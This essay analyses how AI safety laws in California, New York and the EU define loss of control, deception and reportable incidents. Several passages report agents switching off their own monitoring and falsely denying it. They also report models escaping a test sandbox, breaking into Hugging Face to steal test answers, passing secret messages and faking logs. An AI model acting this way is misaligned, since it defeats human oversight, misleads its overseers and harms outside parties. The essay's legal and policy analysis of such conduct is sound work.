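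The drafters described the rogue model by its conduct. One kind of "critical harm" was mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did something that would be a crime if a human had done it. This mostly avoided arguments about whether software can have goals. But the crime had to be one that requires "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", so a court would have had to imagine a human in the model's place and consider that person's state of mind.

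Companies would have had to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" within 72 hours, even if it had caused no such disaster and hurt nobody. The term meant an event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm in one of several ways. These included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", the escape of a model's weights, and the "critical failure of technical or administrative controls".

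### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then appointed a working group of experts, and Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as based on its recommendations. The new bill dropped the requirements for an off switch and auditors, along with the general duty of reasonable care. It mainly required developers to publish how they were managing catastrophic risk and to follow what they published.

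SB 53 is the first of these texts to put loss of control into its operative clauses. Its "catastrophic risk" includes a disaster caused by a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A California State Assembly analysis sets out four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury;
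- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Wiener's office said in a press release that the bill required reports of "loss of model control". The bill's text requires them only when somebody has been hurt. A lawmaker who relied on the press release when voting for the bill could reasonably have thought that a loss of control had to be reported even if it hurt nobody.

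The bill became narrower in some respects and broader in others as it went through the legislature. In July 2025 the State Assembly's analysis still described a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the death threshold to 50. According to another legislative analysis, late amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law had been stronger before the technology industry lobbied against parts of it, and that it traded away safety and liability provisions.

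New York went through the same argument faster. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like California's bill in 2024, it also listed behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of control as reportable incidents if they gave evidence of increased risk. Hochul signed the act in December, but only after legislators had agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

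Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. They replace the original text with one close to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists what the final version lacks, including outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, and notes that it kept the 72-hour deadline. The new text is more specific, as Hochul wanted, because it is easier to tell whether someone has suffered bodily injury than whether a failure was "critical". But injuries come after the failure, so a law meant to give warning needs to cover the failure itself.

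The findings at the front of the two laws also differ slightly. California's legislature wrote that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York's copied the sentence but left out the list.

### How a probability becomes a "material" risk

None of these texts puts a percentage on the risk of disaster. The order refers to a "serious" risk, SB 1047 to an "unreasonable" one, and SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act to a "foreseeable and material" one.

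Calling a risk "unreasonable" means comparing it with the cost of reducing it. California law already holds people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care", as a California State Senate analysis of SB 1047 pointed out. American judges often explain such standards with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A person is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 million in damage, and one more round of testing would remove that chance. P × L is then $50,000, so it is unreasonable to skip a test that costs $20,000 but not one that costs $2 million. If the chance is 1 in 100, P × L is $5 million, and skipping the $2 million test is also unreasonable.

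Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, and SB 1047 gave them other factors to weigh, such as how a company's precautions compared with those of its rivals. But someone still has to estimate the probability of harm. Under the law, the developer does so first and a judge does so afterwards.

A harm is foreseeable if a sensible developer could have anticipated that kind of harm, even if it was unlikely. A risk is material if it is large enough to matter to a decision. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.1% can agree that it is both foreseeable and material, so legislators who would never settle on a p(doom) can vote for the same clause. But nobody knows how small a risk has to be before it stops being material, and SB 53 uses the word repeatedly. The law covers a "material" risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster, and a developer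 must report a deceptive model only if the risk has "materially increased". A different standard applies to employees, who are legally protected for reporting a danger only if it is "specific and substantial", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

The bills also use different verbs. Under SB 1047 an incident had to increase the risk, whereas SB 53 covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that "demonstrates" increased risk. An event can demonstrate a risk without increasing it. If an employer discovers that his night watchman has been working for burglars all year, the discovery shows that the risk of burglary was higher than he thought, but doesn't raise it. SB 53 can be read as covering deception that reveals an existing risk as well as deception that increases it, and that reading would make the clause much more useful.

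### An agent that switches off its monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought this behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

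In a simplified example, an agent built on a model above the compute threshold is clearing a backlog of software jobs at a large AI company. It switches off some of the logging that slows the work. When an engineer asks, it says it has changed nothing. The engineer finds the change the next morning and reverses it. Nobody is hurt, and nobody outside the company is affected.

Executive Order 14110's definition describes the agent's behaviour better than any of the later texts, because a model that lies to hide from oversight is evading it "through means of deception". But the company would not have had to report the event, since the order dealt with training, security and test results. If red-teamers had provoked the same behaviour in a test, the company might have had to report it, depending on what NIST's guidance covered. In any case, Trump had revoked the order 21 months before the event.

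**SB 1047** would probably have covered the case, because the agent disabled part of the monitoring, which is a technical control, and no user had requested that. The lie would have been irrelevant. The company could have argued that the failure was not "critical", that the agent had misread an instruction rather than acted without one, or that a night of missing logs did not demonstrably increase the risk of a disaster. These are decent arguments, especially the last. But the 72-hour reporting period would have started as soon as the company had grounds for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, and a cautious lawyer would have advised it to report. The same is true of the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it.

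SB 53's clause on loss of control does not apply because nobody was injured. Its clause on deception could apply, and parts of it fit the incident well, since the agent acted against its own developer's monitoring during ordinary work, not in a test.

The order of events is one difficulty in applying the law, which covers a model that uses deception "to subvert" monitoring. This agent subverted the monitoring openly, with permissions it already had, and lied afterwards. The state could argue that the lie was part of the subversion because it kept the logging off until morning. That argument would fail if the agent had lied only after the engineer restored the logs.

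Another question is whether the false answer was deceptive at all. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that deception is hard to define if it depends on an agent's "intentions". A model can also give a false answer because it has lost track of what it did. Deciding whether an answer was "deceptive" therefore raises again the question about goals, which the drafters had tried to avoid.

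The hardest condition is "materially increased catastrophic risk", which may depend more on the model's capabilities than on the lie itself. If the agent ran on a model that could do little except tidy software, its lie would have little bearing on the chance of 50 deaths. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had judged its model Astra potentially able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. If a model like that lies about its monitoring, the state has a strong argument that the risk is greater than anyone had assumed, at least if "demonstrates" covers discovering that the risk was already higher. No court has interpreted the clause, and a company that chose not to report could defend its decision.

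New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California's law, so it has the same uncertainties. The definition was not yet in force in October 2026. From January 2027, a company that reasonably believes such an incident has occurred will have 72 hours to report it. The state's new office within the Department of Financial Services can write rules, which might settle some of these uncertainties before a court does.

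Both states also require disclosures that do not depend on an injury or a lie. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of using models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An agent that switched off its logging could well appear in such a summary, though the public would not see the summary. But developers have to summarize only the assessments they have done. Arnold and Llerena point out that when a report depends on an assessment with no minimum standard, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it.

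### The hack that California did not have to hear about

The first public test of SB 53 was more serious. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was using a sealed computing environment to measure how well its models could hack. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. As KQED put it, the models had been told to hack, but "were not told to leave the building". Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later.

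Forum writers had for years described roughly this behavior, in which a system slips its constraints because doing so helps it reach its goal. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack under SB 53. Because nobody had died or been injured, only the deception clause could have required a report. The exception for tests probably did not apply, since the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But they doubted that an attack with limited financial damage demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass death, and no public information at that point showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

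At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR (formerly ARC Evals) later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research published these findings in late August. Faking a log is a very clear case of a "deceptive technique" against monitoring, so the office's answer looks weaker now than when Snow gave it. Whether the hack met the condition about catastrophic risk is still open to argument. The office has not changed its position, and its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

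That is a fair description of the law, but it would be odd if a law about evading human control did not cover this incident. Arnold and Llerena propose that loss of control and deception should each be enough to require a report, though neither should be necessary. They also propose that companies report anything unexpected that changes what governments know about the risks. Their best argument is that a company often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception, or showed increased risk, until someone has investigated, and the present wording does not require a report until the company can tell.

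### Speculative in 2024, too narrow in 2026

Two years earlier, most of the criticism had come from the other direction. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them "science fiction". Guest had warned that the words "AGI" and "superintelligence" would provoke that reaction. SB 1047 contained neither, but the critics recognised the scenario behind its legal language and objected to it.

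Wiener told Mission Local, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," and he believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face hack. The bill probably would have required the hack to be reported, because the agents did something no user had asked for and the controls around them failed. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the hack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, thinks that mandatory audits would at least have been under way. Bores, who also called the veto a mistake, argued that in national security "you don't wait for an attack" before planning the response.

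Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still thought the federal government should regulate AI. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, though some federal bills now go further than the states and define superintelligence. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

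OpenAI, the company at the centre of the affair, had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, a legislator from Illinois, which had adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident, called on AI companies to make a safety pact. Their statement, quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), warned about "models going rogue", a phrase that none of their laws contains.

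Nobody has publicly identified a critical safety incident that a company reported under SB 53 in 2026. There may have been some, since the reports are exempt from public records requests and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. They call the law a critical first step that will produce evidence for better laws, but add that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

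Other parts of the law may have more effect than the duty to report incidents. SB 53 makes large developers follow their own published frameworks, so a company's own term can become an obligation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, described a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", but the group said it had not done so for its newest models. If the group is right, OpenAI could be in breach of the law even if no model had escaped.

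California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the hack. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its model security. On 16 November the state sued. It alleges that poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). To prove that, the state will have to show what OpenAI knew and what precautions it took, but it won't have to establish the agents' goals.

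## Alignment in the EU's AI Act and code of practice

The American laws described what a runaway model might do but mostly left out why. European officials kept more of the explanation. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions "alignment with human intent". A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 lists "power-seeking" among the tendencies that developers of the most advanced models should look for.

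### Systemic risk in a product-safety law

The Act is "a product safety legislation at heart", as Smuha puts it in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*. It treats an AI system as something a company sells, like a toy or a lift, and applies stricter rules to riskier uses. Classifying by use works for software that ranks job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The Act therefore has separate rules for such models, with extra duties for those that carry "systemic risk".

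The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. The risk can also spread "at scale across the value chain", from one model to the many products that other companies build on it. Human extinction would presumably qualify, although few people who worry about it would describe it as an impact on the Union market. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which gives the Act's definitions, defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so an unlikely disaster can still count if it is severe enough.

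A model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. Like the British government's definition of October 2023, this definition depends on how a model compares with other models, not on whether it is dangerous. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold.

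The word "alignment" appears in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but impose no duties. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the same words as the Bletchley Declaration, and to models that copy themselves or train other models. The legislators attributed these concerns to "international approaches", which let them include the concerns without saying how seriously they took them. The recital also covers bias, disinformation and privacy. It ends with the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", a disaster far larger than those product safety usually deals with but far smaller than those discussed on the forums.

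### Forum ideas in the code

The Act leaves the details to the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, though signing is not conclusive proof. A company that refuses has to show compliance some other way. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and those in charge of the safety chapter already knew the vocabulary of AI safety. They included Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who had signed the 22-word statement on extinction; Markus Anderljung, lead author of the July 2023 paper on frontier AI; and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had worked in the British science department.

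The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signatories must always assess this risk and three others: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The definition of loss of control also lists possible causes, and an appendix lists capabilities and "propensities", or tendencies, that could contribute to any systemic risk. Many of them come almost unchanged from the forums.

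| Idea on the forums | Wording in the code | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system pursues something its makers did not want | "misalignment with human intent" | Tendencies; causes of loss of control |
| Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources | "power-seeking" | Tendencies; causes of loss of control |
| A system protects its present goals from its makers | "harmful resistance to goal modification" | Tendencies; similar wording in the causes of loss of control |
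| A model can tell when someone is testing it | "self-reasoning" | Capabilities; causes of loss of control |
| A model hides its abilities during a test | "under-performing" | Definition of deception |
| AI speeds up the building of better AI | "capabilities to automate AI research and development" | Capabilities |
| A model copies itself out of the building | "self-exfiltration" | Insider threats; incidents to report |

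The drafters put "power-seeking" in quotation marks in the list of tendencies, perhaps to avoid suggesting that a model wants anything, but left the marks off in the definition of loss of control. They also listed misalignment with human values as a separate tendency, restoring the word "values", which the Bletchley Declaration had dropped. Their example of this misalignment, "disregard for fundamental rights", partly answers the question of whose values count, at least in Europe.

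The code's definition of deception covers behaviour that systematically gives others false beliefs. This mostly avoids having to prove a model's intentions, a problem Arnold and Llerena raised about California's law. But a single lie, like the one told by the agent that switched off its logging, might not count as systematic. The code's definition of insider threats includes a developer's own model alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, so a signatory's security plan has to account for a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems.

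None of these passages mentions extinction, AGI or superintelligence. The code mostly describes how harm might happen, whereas the Center for AI Safety's statement named the outcome its organisers feared without explaining how it might come about. Apollo Research, the safety lab, points out that "loss of control" now appears in the code, in California's SB 53 and in a US Senate bill, but that policymakers still lack an "actionable, shared understanding" of the term. California's reporting clause requires a death or an injury, while the code's definition requires neither. The code also gives no figure for "reliably", so a company has to decide how often a shutdown command may fail.

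### Why a code could use these words

The code's drafters assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, most of which would already employ people who study power-seeking. The Act had a much wider audience, since members of the European Parliament had to vote on it, judges across the EU have to apply it, and it has to work in 24 languages. The code's only official version is in English, so nobody had to agree on translations of terms like "power-seeking".

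The code's terms can also be less precise than those in SB 53. Under SB 53, a company's duty to report can depend on whether its model used "deceptive techniques", so lawyers will argue about exactly what that phrase means. In the code, "power-seeking" is mainly something for companies to test for. The Commission cannot fine a company merely because its model has that tendency, so a rough description is enough. The drafters also asked readers to interpret doubtful terms in good faith and recommended updating the chapter about every two years, while legislators can rarely count on good-faith readings or regular updates.

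A rough description allows a company to run a weak test for power-seeking, find none, and truthfully report that it looked.

### From a listed tendency to a report

Loss of control is one of the risks that every signatory must assess, so a signatory releasing a new model has to start work before it knows whether the model seeks power. It writes scenarios in which people could lose control of the model. For example, an agent that manages the company's servers might give itself more access than its task needs. The company then tests the model for the relevant abilities and tendencies, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a range of percentages or a full probability distribution. Unlike Schumer's guests, who had thirty seconds to give their estimates, a signatory has to justify its estimate in writing.

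The company must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For loss of control, it might put a model that can copy itself to another server in a higher tier than one that cannot. The code requires tiers to depend on capabilities and makes tendencies optional. That is reasonable for weak models, which can't do much harm whatever their tendencies, and capabilities are usually easier to measure. But a company could then write tiers that ignore power-seeking altogether, and a very capable model that began to seek power would stay in the same tier.

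The company also has to forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached. Forum members would recognise this as a request for timelines, and the drafters allow the forecast to be a probability distribution.

If the company judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin, it can go ahead. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add protections and assess it again. Those protections might include cleaning the training data, monitoring the model's outputs or limiting access to vetted users. The company sets the criteria and judges its own model, but it has to defend both the criteria and the judgment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It normally sends the Office a report by the time of release, with its reasoning, its test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. The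 report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

Someone at the company has to be responsible for all this. The safest way to comply is to have the executives who run research or products manage the risk and another executive monitor them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) calls the division of responsibilities the point in this part of the code that most needs clarification.

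Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. The five-day rule explicitly includes cyberattacks and models that copy their own weights out of secure storage, and it applies even if no one is injured. Read literally, it covers the attack on Hugging Face, though California's emergency office decided that the state's own law did not cover that attack.

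### The disputes over scope

Companies, civil-society groups and independent experts all commented on the drafts. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but do not say who asked for which changes. The texts show some of the results, such as the reduction from 16 commitments for models with systemic risk in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to 10 in the final version. The third draft also left out numerical performance indicators and strengthened the reporting duties instead. It probably already named loss of control as a risk, because METR's sample company policy, which was based mainly on that draft, listed the same four risks.

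The recital had named discrimination alongside control and weapons, but the code does not include it among the four risks that signatories must always assess. The code instead puts it with privacy and freedom of expression in a longer list of examples, which companies consult when they look for other systemic risks. A company could examine discrimination and decide that it is not a systemic risk of its model. Groups that defend fundamental rights can fairly complain, as critics did at Bletchley, that harms people already suffer have again received lower priority.

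The drafters can answer that complaint with the Act's legal definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination is a familiar harm, but much simpler software can cause it. Loss of control, the forums' most speculative fear, fits the definition far better because only a very capable model could evade its makers for long. A short list also suits developers, since every extra risk means more tests.

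The chairs disagreed openly with the Commission about how many companies the duties should cover. They had told the AI Office "clearly and repeatedly" that they were writing for 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures based on capability, and make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

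That would spare smaller companies much work, but it could also leave out dangerous models. The small company imagined earlier, whose outdated model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, could argue that this risk was no longer specific to frontier models.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine companies for another year (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

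The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not delay any of this. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 or August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). During the negotiations, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can therefore already ask a company about power-seeking, while most of the rules on the everyday decisions that worried critics at Bletchley are still at least a year away.

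The chairs had asked for a safety unit of 100 people, but the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

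By then the Office also had a real case to consider. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The code's deadline runs from the day a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so this does not prove that OpenAI missed it. An Anthropic model had also reached the internet during testing that summer and broken into three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

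Officials now use the technical vocabulary among specialists and plainer words in public. On 9 October the European Commission convened its scientific panel to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models" and "recursive self-improvement". Three years earlier, the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had disputed Stilgoe's account of where the term "frontier AI" came from. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told an audience in Dublin that AI "must remain under human direction".

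Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026). Some lawyers are less sure, because the Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Andrš argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the Act may cover even models a company never releases. The code's signatories have accepted that they should manage risks during development, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope. If the exemption does cover internal testing, the Commission will have the least power during that testing, when a company is most likely to discover that its model resists control.

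In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. Its sources thought the escapes might count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it was "currently assessing the replies" from the two companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

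## From forum essays to memos and draft bills

The European Commission appointed experts to turn concerns raised on the forums into a code of practice. In Washington, advocates who want a particular AI law usually have to write it themselves, and few have. One exception was the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group that opened in June 2023 and ran out of money in mid-2025. In its last weeks, its director, Jason Green-Lowe, who posted on the forums as Mass_Driver, wrote *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), seven long posts on what he had learned. He thought the movement had plenty of good ideas for governing AI but hardly anyone to present them to legislators.

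Green-Lowe wrote very differently for forum readers and for Congress. On the forum, he wrote that unless AI developers' incentives change, "most of us probably die" soon after one of them builds superintelligence. In the introduction to its bill, *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy offers to help Congress "effectively prepare for the catastrophic risks that AI could pose".

### A bill and 406 meetings

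CAIP started with four volunteers who had no political experience. Green-Lowe, a lawyer, had worked on product safety cases and helped homeless shelters follow federal rules. By January 2025 he had a staff of ten, including former aides to a Republican and a Democrat in the House. CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices in just under two years, and it tried to meet for half an hour every quarter with most of the staffers who handled AI.

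CAIP published its first model bill in April 2024 and a revised version a year later. Under the 2025 version, the developer of a very advanced model would need a permit, which would depend on an audit by an independent private firm. A new federal office would check the audits and could block a model's release. Anyone selling at least 100 specialised AI chips wholesale in a quarter would have to report the sales. People who together suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue, and officials would have emergency powers to stop a system that was escaping human control. To appeal to Republicans, CAIP had made the bill rely more on private auditors and less on the agency than the 2024 version did, which changed the policy itself as well as its description.

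Green-Lowe believed that a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence research, if governments could enforce it, would probably protect people better than audits, but the bill did not include one. When CAIP's lobbyists raised a ban or a pause with staffers, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but when they talked about "mandatory security audits", staffers invited them back to meet more senior colleagues. Green-Lowe also told forum readers that the bill would give the government the staff and information it would need to order a pause later.

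By May 2025 CAIP had not found a powerful sponsor for the bill. Green-Lowe's best evidence of influence was that three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their own bills, for example to give a safety office more power. He would not name the offices, and none of the three bills passed. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. After CAIP closed, one of its former researchers wrote that nobody really knows how much difference the group made.

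### What a draft shows that an essay can hide

Green-Lowe estimated how much time a staffer can give one idea. Someone who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas has 500 hours for technology. If technology includes 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if there are 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour a year. Allowing for interruptions, he put the real figure at 20 or 30 minutes. These inputs are guesses, but they indicate the rough scale.

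A staffer with half an hour can't work out how a general idea would operate in practice, so Green-Lowe wanted advocates to work it out first. He listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but nobody had turned into usable text. In 2020, for instance, the Centre for the Governance of AI had suggested that AI companies promise to share extraordinary profits with the rest of humanity. Its researchers had worked out a scale of payments, like tax brackets, but no one had written the clause that a company would add to its charter.

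He also thought that drafting a bill improves the idea behind it. CAIP's bill called for a new office, and its lobbyists were often asked which Cabinet department would run it. An essayist could have just written "the government", but CAIP had to study how the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. It also talked to people at NIST, the standards agency inside Commerce. NIST seemed a natural home for the office because it already published guidance on AI risk, but it is not a regulator, and CAIP learned that it did not want to host enforcement work. Green-Lowe pointed out that a literature review would not have revealed this, because academics seldom write about what NIST wants. CAIP concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office.

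Senator Mitt Romney reached the same conclusion in a bill introduced in December 2024, eight months after he and three colleagues outlined it in a two-page framework. The bill was narrower than CAIP's. Its findings describe the risks that "bad actors" could misuse AI and that AI could help people develop biological and chemical weapons. Green-Lowe complained that the bill did nothing about misaligned AI.

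CAIP's own drafts left some questions open. One of its founders wanted developers to carry insurance, but the group never settled how much coverage to require, how large the deductible could be, or what would happen if a disaster bankrupted the insurer. Other people's proposals also contained weak numbers. Stuart Russell had suggested banning autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms of small drones that hunt people. Green-Lowe traced the figure to an 1868 declaration about exploding bullets and noted that engineers might well build such a drone at 300 grams.

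### A half-page memo about chips

Few staffers will read a bill from a stranger, so the Center for AI Policy published other documents with its bill. Its *Release* of the 2024 version came with a one-page summary, like Wasil's handout, and an explanation of each section. For the 2025 version, its *Model Legislation* page also offered a cost estimate and a policy brief.

Memos in Washington usually begin with the main point, which soldiers call "bottom line up front", while forum essays usually build up to it. The first two sentences should contain the request, because the reader may stop there. The writer then explains the problem in a few lines, with a fact or two that the staffer can check, and says who would do what and under which legal power. The memo ends with the cost, the strongest objection and a short answer to it, and a name and telephone number. Listing supporters and opponents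 also helps, because congressional offices often asked CAIP what some other group thought of its policy. The evidence and the bill text go in attachments.

Monitoring computing power is a good test of the format, because it was one of Green-Lowe's orphaned policies. He credited Yonadav Shavit with working out in 2023 how often inspectors would need to check chips, but nobody had settled who the inspectors would be, what the penalties were, or who would pay for the hardware. Here is an invented forum paragraph on the subject:

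> Compute is the best lever we have, since it's the one input to a training run that is physical, concentrated and countable. If governments can't see where the chips are, they can't verify a pause, and any deal to slow down is unenforceable. I'd guess good monitoring takes a few points off p(doom) on short timelines. There are lots of details to work out, but directionally this seems robustly good.

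A lobbyist might have turned it into this memo for a senator's technology adviser in early 2025. The 100-chip threshold comes from CAIP's bill, and the other details are made up:

> We ask the Senator to introduce the attached two-page bill creating a register of large AI chip sales, and to request $1 million a year for it from the Appropriations Committee. Training the most powerful AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, and the government has no list of who in the United States owns them. If a model trained here caused an emergency, officials would not know whom to call. Under the bill, a wholesaler that sells 100 or more of these chips in a quarter would tell the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which already enforces the rules on chip exports, who bought them and where they went. The Bureau would keep the register confidential and could fine sellers that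 did not report. The annual budget would cover four analysts at $200,000 each, including benefits, and $200,000 for a database. Sellers will dislike the paperwork, but they already record buyers and delivery addresses to send invoices.

The memo's details also make the proposal easier to attack. A buyer could get 99 chips from each of ten wholesalers without appearing in the register. A company that rents chips from a cloud provider wouldn't appear either, although it could train a dangerous model on them. The forum paragraph contains no rule that someone could evade, so an expert would probably not have objected to it.

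The memo leaves out p(doom), which the adviser doesn't need, but it also leaves out the pause, which is a more serious omission. A senator might support a register for emergencies and be angry to learn later that the people who proposed it wanted it partly so that the government could halt AI development. One more sentence would fix this: "The register would also help the government to stop the largest training runs if Congress ever decided to." Some offices would lose interest after reading that, but CAIP had already said the same thing on a public forum, where any opponent could find it.

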